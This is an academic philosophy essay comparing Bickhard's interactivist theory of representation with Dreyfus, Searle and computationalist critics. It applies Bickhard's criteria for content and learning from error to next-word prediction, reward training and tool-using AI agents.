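Bickhard and Terveen accept Dreyfus's attack on context-free features and the priority he gives to skill. But they think encodings would fail even if the world did consist of such features. Suppose a program operates in a micro-world of red and blue blocks, and its programmer has listed every fact that could be relevant. Dreyfus's problem of context does not arise there, but Bickhard can still ask what makes the symbol RED represent red for the program.

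A computer could also solve Dreyfus's problem without answering Bickhard's objection. If a program became as good as people at picking out what matters in ordinary situations, that would be strong evidence against Dreyfus's claims about what formal methods can do. Bickhard could accept that the program had this ability and still deny that its symbols had content. Better performance therefore wouldn't refute his argument, but this also means that we can't tell from performance alone whether he is right.

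Bickhard and Dreyfus also seem to disagree about whether skill involves representation at all. In a later paper on skilled action, Dreyfus argues that neither maximal grip nor the "intentional arc" requires representations in the mind or brain. The intentional arc is the close connection between skilled people and the world, in which past experience shapes how things look to them and what they feel drawn to do. Bickhard, by contrast, thinks that even a frog's readiness to flick its tongue involves a simple representation.

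Susser considers this difference superficial. On his reading, Dreyfus denies only that representations are the basic components of thought, and Bickhard agrees that more basic processes produce them. This is largely right, and much of the dispute is about which processes should be called "representation". But there is also a substantive question about whether skill involves anything that can be true or false. The gallery visitor who stands too close has a poor grip on the painting, and can improve it by stepping back. Dreyfus describes this as doing better or worse. For Bickhard, a failed action can also show that the system had taken the world to be a certain way, and that this was false. If he is right, skill already contains the beginnings of truth and falsehood. Otherwise, a theory of skill still needs to explain how creatures come to have beliefs.

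Sharkey (2023), in *Dreyfus on AI*, makes a related criticism from a different tradition. Comparing Dreyfus with the philosopher and theologian Bernard Lonergan, Sharkey argues that Dreyfus rightly rejected an overly intellectual picture of the mind but then neglected consciousness and intentionality. Bickhard makes intentionality central to his theory, though he writes less about consciousness in the works discussed here.

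Susser suggests using Bickhard's account to extend Dreyfus's beyond human beings. Dreyfus's account depends so heavily on human bodies and lives that, on Susser's reading, artificial human intelligence would effectively require a copy of the human body and a human upbringing. Bickhard describes what intelligent creatures have in common in terms of physical processes, so his account could apply to an octopus or to a machine unlike any animal.

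Bickhard and Dreyfus disagree most clearly about connectionism. Dreyfus was more open to neural networks than to classical programs because networks can learn from examples without a programmer breaking the world into facts and rules. He argued that simulated networks have some important structural features of the intentional arc. Bickhard and Terveen reject this relative openness. Bickhard holds that a network still learns only a correspondence, so it might escape Dreyfus's criticism of rules but still have the fault Bickhard finds in encodings.

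| | Searle | Dreyfus | Bickhard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with computationalism? | Formal rules alone cannot produce meaning. | Rules and separate facts cannot capture context or skill. | Encodings borrow their content, so they cannot be its original source. |
| Could a machine have content? | Yes, but not just by running a program. | Perhaps, but a humanlike mind would need a humanlike life. | Yes, with the right organisation. |
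| What would it need? | Causal powers equal to those of a brain | A body, skills and a stake in what happens | Well-timed interaction, and anticipations whose failure it can detect |
| What about neural networks? | They understand no more than other programs do. | They share some features of human skill. | Training gives them correspondences, but no content of their own. |

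## Computationalist replies and the test of present AI systems

Few defenders of computationalism have replied to Bickhard directly. PhilArchive lists eleven works that cite *Troubles with Computationalism*, and Bickhard wrote or co-wrote six of them. The best-known replies answer a more general objection, that computation is not enough to give mental states content.

### Computation without content

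Piccinini, in *The Resilience of Computationalism*, puts many objections into one form: cognition includes some feature X, computation is not sufficient for X, so cognition is not computation. X might be conscious experience, mathematical insight or intentionality. Piccinini replies that hardly anyone thinks computation explains everything about the mind. He defends the weaker claim that it is an important part of explaining most cognitive processes. Psychologists who describe a task as computation over representations presuppose some account of how the representations get their content, but that account can come from elsewhere.

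In *Objections to Computationalism*, Miłkowski argues that "computers need no semantics to be computers." He gives the example of an AND gate, a circuit whose output is on only when both its inputs are on. The gate computes, although its states need not be about anything. It carries what he calls structural information, but so does anything that can be in more than one state. He thinks a theory of content needs further notions, such as biological function, and he lists Bickhard among the theorists who use them.

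This reply is a substantial concession to Bickhard, because it means that symbols do not get content just by taking part in a computation and that Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation" must be abandoned. Computationalists can still claim that brains compute, and they can keep most of their working science. A model of how children carry in addition can still predict their mistakes, whichever theory of content is right. But Fodor's account of how thoughts can be both causes and reasons still needs symbols with content. Piccinini also accepts a warning from the philosopher Mark Sprevak that computationalism would lose most of its interest if computation contributed little to explaining the hard cases, such as intentionality.

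The reply assumes that content can be added to a computation that is already complete. A causal theorist could simply attach a camera to the toy program about cups and tables, so that cups cause the word "cup" to appear, and leave the rules unchanged. Bickhard would have to rebuild the program so that the sentence "the table is not empty" affected what it tried next, and so that the attempt could fail. The rebuilt program might still be computational, but the theory of its content would also be a theory of how it worked.

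Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, doubt that a machine computes anything until somebody describes it as computing. They rely on an argument by Spencer and colleagues about logic gates. A gate that gives a high voltage only when both inputs are high is an AND gate if high voltage counts as 1. If low voltage counts as 1, the same gate is an OR gate, because it gives 1 whenever at least one input is 1.

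Miłkowski has a good answer to the more extreme idea that anything can count as computing anything. He asks why people buy new computers if they could just ascribe new software to their old ones. Relabelling the voltages turns an AND gate into an OR gate, but it won't turn one gate into a chess program. Bishop and Nasuto also discuss Kanai's reply that "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." The voltages affect each other whatever anyone calls them. Bishop and Nasuto respond that someone still has to decide which mechanisms count as having the same organisation. But the same objection would apply to metabolism, which they think is real enough to explain consciousness, because someone also has to decide which chemical processes count as metabolism.

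In *Computers Aren't Syntax All the Way Down*, Bozşahin (2018) addresses the 1996 chapter by name. He objects that Bickhard wrongly attributes to computationalism the assumption that a Turing machine's symbols are proxies for mental representations. This is fair to Turing, but Newell, Simon and Fodor did think that the symbols in a mind represent things. Bozşahin also says that explaining the mind with a computer requires an empirical theory of content, so he and Bickhard agree that such a theory is missing.

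Miłkowski, who names Bickhard and Terveen in his discussion of timing, grants that a Turing machine has only abstract steps, but says that critics confuse this mathematical model with physical computers, which run in real time. Piccinini adds that the differential equations many of these critics prefer have the same limitation, because their time variable could count seconds or years until someone supplies a scale. This comparison slightly overstates the similarity, since an equation for a swing's motion fixes the relative lengths of the parts of its cycle, while a list of steps does not. But an engineer can add the missing timing, so the timing argument is mainly an objection to an incomplete description of computers.

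### Content from biological function

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain content without requiring that it be available to the system itself. He started from natural information, the kind of correspondence that links smoke to fire. In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) calls Dretske's project the most sustained attempt to get from such information to representation.

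Suppose a young jay eats an orange butterfly and gets sick. A state in its visual system, B, occurs whenever butterflies of this kind are in view, and after the bad meal B begins to stop the jay from pecking. B comes to have this effect because it carries information about the butterflies. A state that had nothing to do with them would not have kept the jay from getting sick again. On Dretske's theory, B has acquired the function of indicating these butterflies, and this function gives B its content.

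B can fail to perform its function, just as a heart can fail to pump. If a harmless butterfly with the same markings sets off B, B misrepresents it. The jay leaves the butterfly alone and never discovers the mistake, but Dretske still counts it as one. Cognitive scientists often talk about representation in a similar way. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), their standard examples are subconscious maps and feature detectors, and a system need not have introspective access to the representations it uses.

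Bickhard can agree about introspection, since his frog does not introspect either. He objects to content that depends on a relation between an inner state and something outside. In a 2005 article, he argued that such content needs an interpreter, whose own content would need explaining. He has also objected to making functions depend on history. A jay that came together by chance this morning, matching the first one atom for atom, would avoid the same butterflies, but B would have no function and no content because the jay has no past. Bickhard concludes that content of this kind makes no difference to what an animal does now.

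The argument about interpreters will not persuade Dretske, who denies that anyone has to interpret B. The argument about history is better, although many real properties depend on the past, such as whether a banknote is genuine or a perfect forgery.

Dretske and Bickhard are closer than this dispute suggests. The jay learned because it got sick, which it could detect without an observer. Dretske's learning period therefore relies on the kind of error Bickhard asks for, one that the system itself can detect. The jay does not detect its second mistake, passing up a harmless meal, but Bickhard requires only that a system be able to detect some of its errors.

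Wu thinks Dretske's account presupposes a good deal, because the jay must already be organised in a way that lets B acquire its new role. That would be a serious problem if the organisation involved content. But Dretske has a reasonable answer, because an animal can get sick and afterwards avoid what it ate without first representing the sickness or the food.

### Interactivism as one model among several

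In *Interactions, Computations, and Experience*, Demetriou, Raftopoulos and Kargopoulos (1999) replied to Bickhard's criticism of their theory of cognitive development. They said that the theory was already interactivist at several levels he had ignored, and that his criticism was one-sided because it assumed that interactivism is the only proper model of the mind. In their view, interactivism, connectionism and computationalism can complement one another, with different approaches suited to different levels of the mind or phases of its development.

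Interactivist and computational explanations seem to complement each other in much of psychology. An interactivist might explain how a child comes to understand quantities by sharing out sweets, and a computational model might then predict which sums the child gets wrong by forgetting to carry. Bickhard need not object, since he allows encodings to stand in for content that a child already has. But the two approaches are harder to combine when explaining where the content of "7" came from. A computationalist who says that "7" is a basic encoding contradicts Bickhard, who says there are no basic encodings.

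### Learning from error

Of Bickhard's arguments, the one about learning bears most directly on today's AI. A system can learn from a mistake only if the mistake changes something inside it. If a program labels a photograph of a wolf "dog" and only its owner notices, nothing in the program changes. The program also cannot compare its symbol with the animal, for the reason given in the old sceptical argument. Bickhard concludes that a system that has only encodings cannot learn from error in the full sense.

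In the 1995 book, he and Terveen do allow such systems a weak kind of learning, in which a program searches a predefined space of possibilities for one that meets its designer's goal. BACON, a program that Simon and two colleagues used to rediscover laws of chemistry, is a good example. Shalin's (2000) review of the book, *Mark H. Bickhard and Loren Terveen, Foundational Issues in Artificial Intelligence*, cites BACON along with other early work on machine learning. BACON's programmers gave it measurements under headings such as weight and volume, and it searched for formulas to fit them. It could find a law that the programmers had not entered, but they had supplied the terms.

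Language models learn differently. In the first stage of training, a model receives part of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Suppose the text begins "the cup is on the", the next word is "table", and the model assigned "table" a probability of 0.25. The penalty, usually called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 1.39. A probability of 0.5 would have given a lower loss, about 0.69. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss on similar text.

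Training a language model is still weak learning by the 1995 standard, because designers choose the goal and fix the number of weights in advance, which defines a space of possible networks. But genes also limit which connections a brain can form, and animals do not choose to be driven by hunger. The complaint about a predefined space is much stronger against BACON than against a language model, because BACON combined terms whose meanings its programmers knew, whereas nobody gives meanings to a network's individual weights before training.

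That doesn't show that the trained network has content. Wu distinguishes statistical encodings, which compress regularities in data, from richer representations, which a system uses because of what they are about. When a richer representation is wrong, the error can register within the system's own organisation. Wu counts a network's weights and internal activity as statistical encodings, and says that language models perform well but have not clearly made the transition to richer representations.

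### Prediction, reward and tools

Bickhard set out his criteria long before present language models existed, so applying them to how these models learn and act is an inference from his work.

Next-word prediction looks like interactivism because the model anticipates something and can be wrong, and the next word is enough to reveal the error without comparing the model's internal states with real cups and tables. But the model does not act on anything in this stage of training. The next word is "table" whatever the model predicted, while the frog anticipates what will happen if it flicks its tongue.

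A training program separate from the model calculates the loss. After training, the model can repeat a mistake many times without any change to its weights. How much this counts against the model depends on whether the system being judged includes the training program, since the two together do register errors and change in response.

Training by reward comes closer to what Bickhard asks for, because the outcome depends on what the model does. For example, the model might write a program, which a checker runs and scores. Training then makes similar attempts more or less likely, depending on the score. In some methods, another component learns to predict the reward, and the difference between the predicted and actual reward drives the learning. This prediction anticipates the result of an action and can be found to be wrong, although the designers still choose what earns a reward.

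An AI agent that uses tools can also detect failures after training. An agent asked to fix a software fault might edit a file, run the tests, be told that one has failed, and try another edit. The failure changes what the agent does next, and the agent does not need an inner picture of the software to compare with the real thing. Without any change to its weights, it can manage every response to failure in Bickhard's 1998 paper except learning. Even its goal resembles Bickhard's minimal kind, since it keeps trying until the tests pass.

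The frog's state A gets its content only from what it makes the frog ready to do. The error message could get content in the same way, even if it is only another string of symbols. By the 1991 and 1993 criteria, the case for attributing a very simple content to the agent, something like "this edit will work here", seems at least as strong as the case for the frog.

Bickhard and Terveen accepted in 1995 that encoding systems could do useful work, but doubted how well they would cope in open conditions, where designers cannot specify in advance everything that might matter. AI agents now do long programming jobs on software that the agents' designers have never seen.

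Tests can check much of this work automatically, so conditions are still closed in one sense. But nobody can list in advance every fact that will matter in a large piece of software, the way researchers once did for a table of coloured blocks. If the doubt is read as a forecast about this kind of work, it now looks mistaken.

Bickhard could fairly reply that the agents improved by acting and checking the results, much as he would recommend. But if acting and detecting errors explains their success, they have a good part of what he thinks content requires. If it doesn't, encodings can support a good deal of skilled work, and it is less clear why a machine would need content.

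### Having something at stake

Bickhard's own remarks on AI add a more demanding condition. Faggella (2015), in *Dr. Mark Bickhard*, asked him about Watson, IBM's question-answering computer. Bickhard argued that Watson could not think, for two reasons. It did not interact with the world, and even if it had, nothing would have counted as success or failure for it, because "computers simply aren't normative."

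The first reason has less force against an agent that runs commands and responds to the results, although Bickhard's examples of interaction were robots and animals. For the second, he again distinguished systems far from thermodynamic equilibrium, such as flames and bacteria, which last only through exchanges with their surroundings, from things like rocks. A robot's metal parts are like the rock, and its battery just runs down.

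Bickhard told Faggella, "I don't think computers could ever have normativity." But he also said that people might one day build machines that are far from equilibrium, and that robots might begin to have a stake in the world by maintaining what they had learned. These remarks are compatible if "computers" means machines as they are built now. In the Brain Inspired interview *BI 109 Mark Bickhard* (2021), he also discussed why the encoding view of representation was holding AI back.

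The notes to that interview describe an anticipation as true if acting on it helps an organism maintain itself, and false if it doesn't. This can't be quite right, because a frog that catches and swallows a poisonous insect has correctly anticipated that flicking its tongue would end in swallowing, even though the insect may kill it. Self-maintenance might explain why success matters to the frog, but the 1993 account better explains what makes the anticipation true.

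Recent writers have used this part of Bickhard's work in debates about AI. Gregoromichelaki (2025), in *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use*, cites him for the view that norms and functions emerge from processes. Bishop and Nasuto use his account of normativity to argue that computation alone cannot make a machine conscious. They think an ordinary robot, however good its sensors, has no interest in its own survival, whereas an organism does because its metabolism continually produces and repairs the parts it depends on.

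Bishop and Nasuto support this with an experiment in which Nasuto and colleagues connected a mobile robot to living rat neurons grown on an array of electrodes. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent back commands. Bishop and Nasuto report no sign of independent agency or understanding, and conclude that living tissue is not enough without the metabolic organisation of a whole animal. The result is weaker evidence than they suggest, because they also hold that a robot could behave exactly like a mouse without understanding anything, so it's unclear what behaviour would have counted as a sign of understanding.

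They also point out that some computationalists concede that current language models are not cognitive agents, since these models lack perception directed at the world, integrated loops of action, goal management and the ability to revise their own models. A language model on its own may lack all of these. But the concession applies less to an agent that edits files and responds to failed tests, since it has at least a loop of action and some goal management.

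Bickhard's definition of function complicates the question of survival because it also counts effects that help other systems of the same kind to exist. Companies keep successful models running and retire poor ones, so a model's good work helps models like it to continue. Bickhard could answer that the company maintains the model, rather than the model maintaining itself. A model's weights can sit unchanged on a disk whether or not the model works well, while a frog that stops catching flies will starve. This difference is real, but it's not obvious why it should decide whether the agent's anticipations are about the software it is trying to fix.
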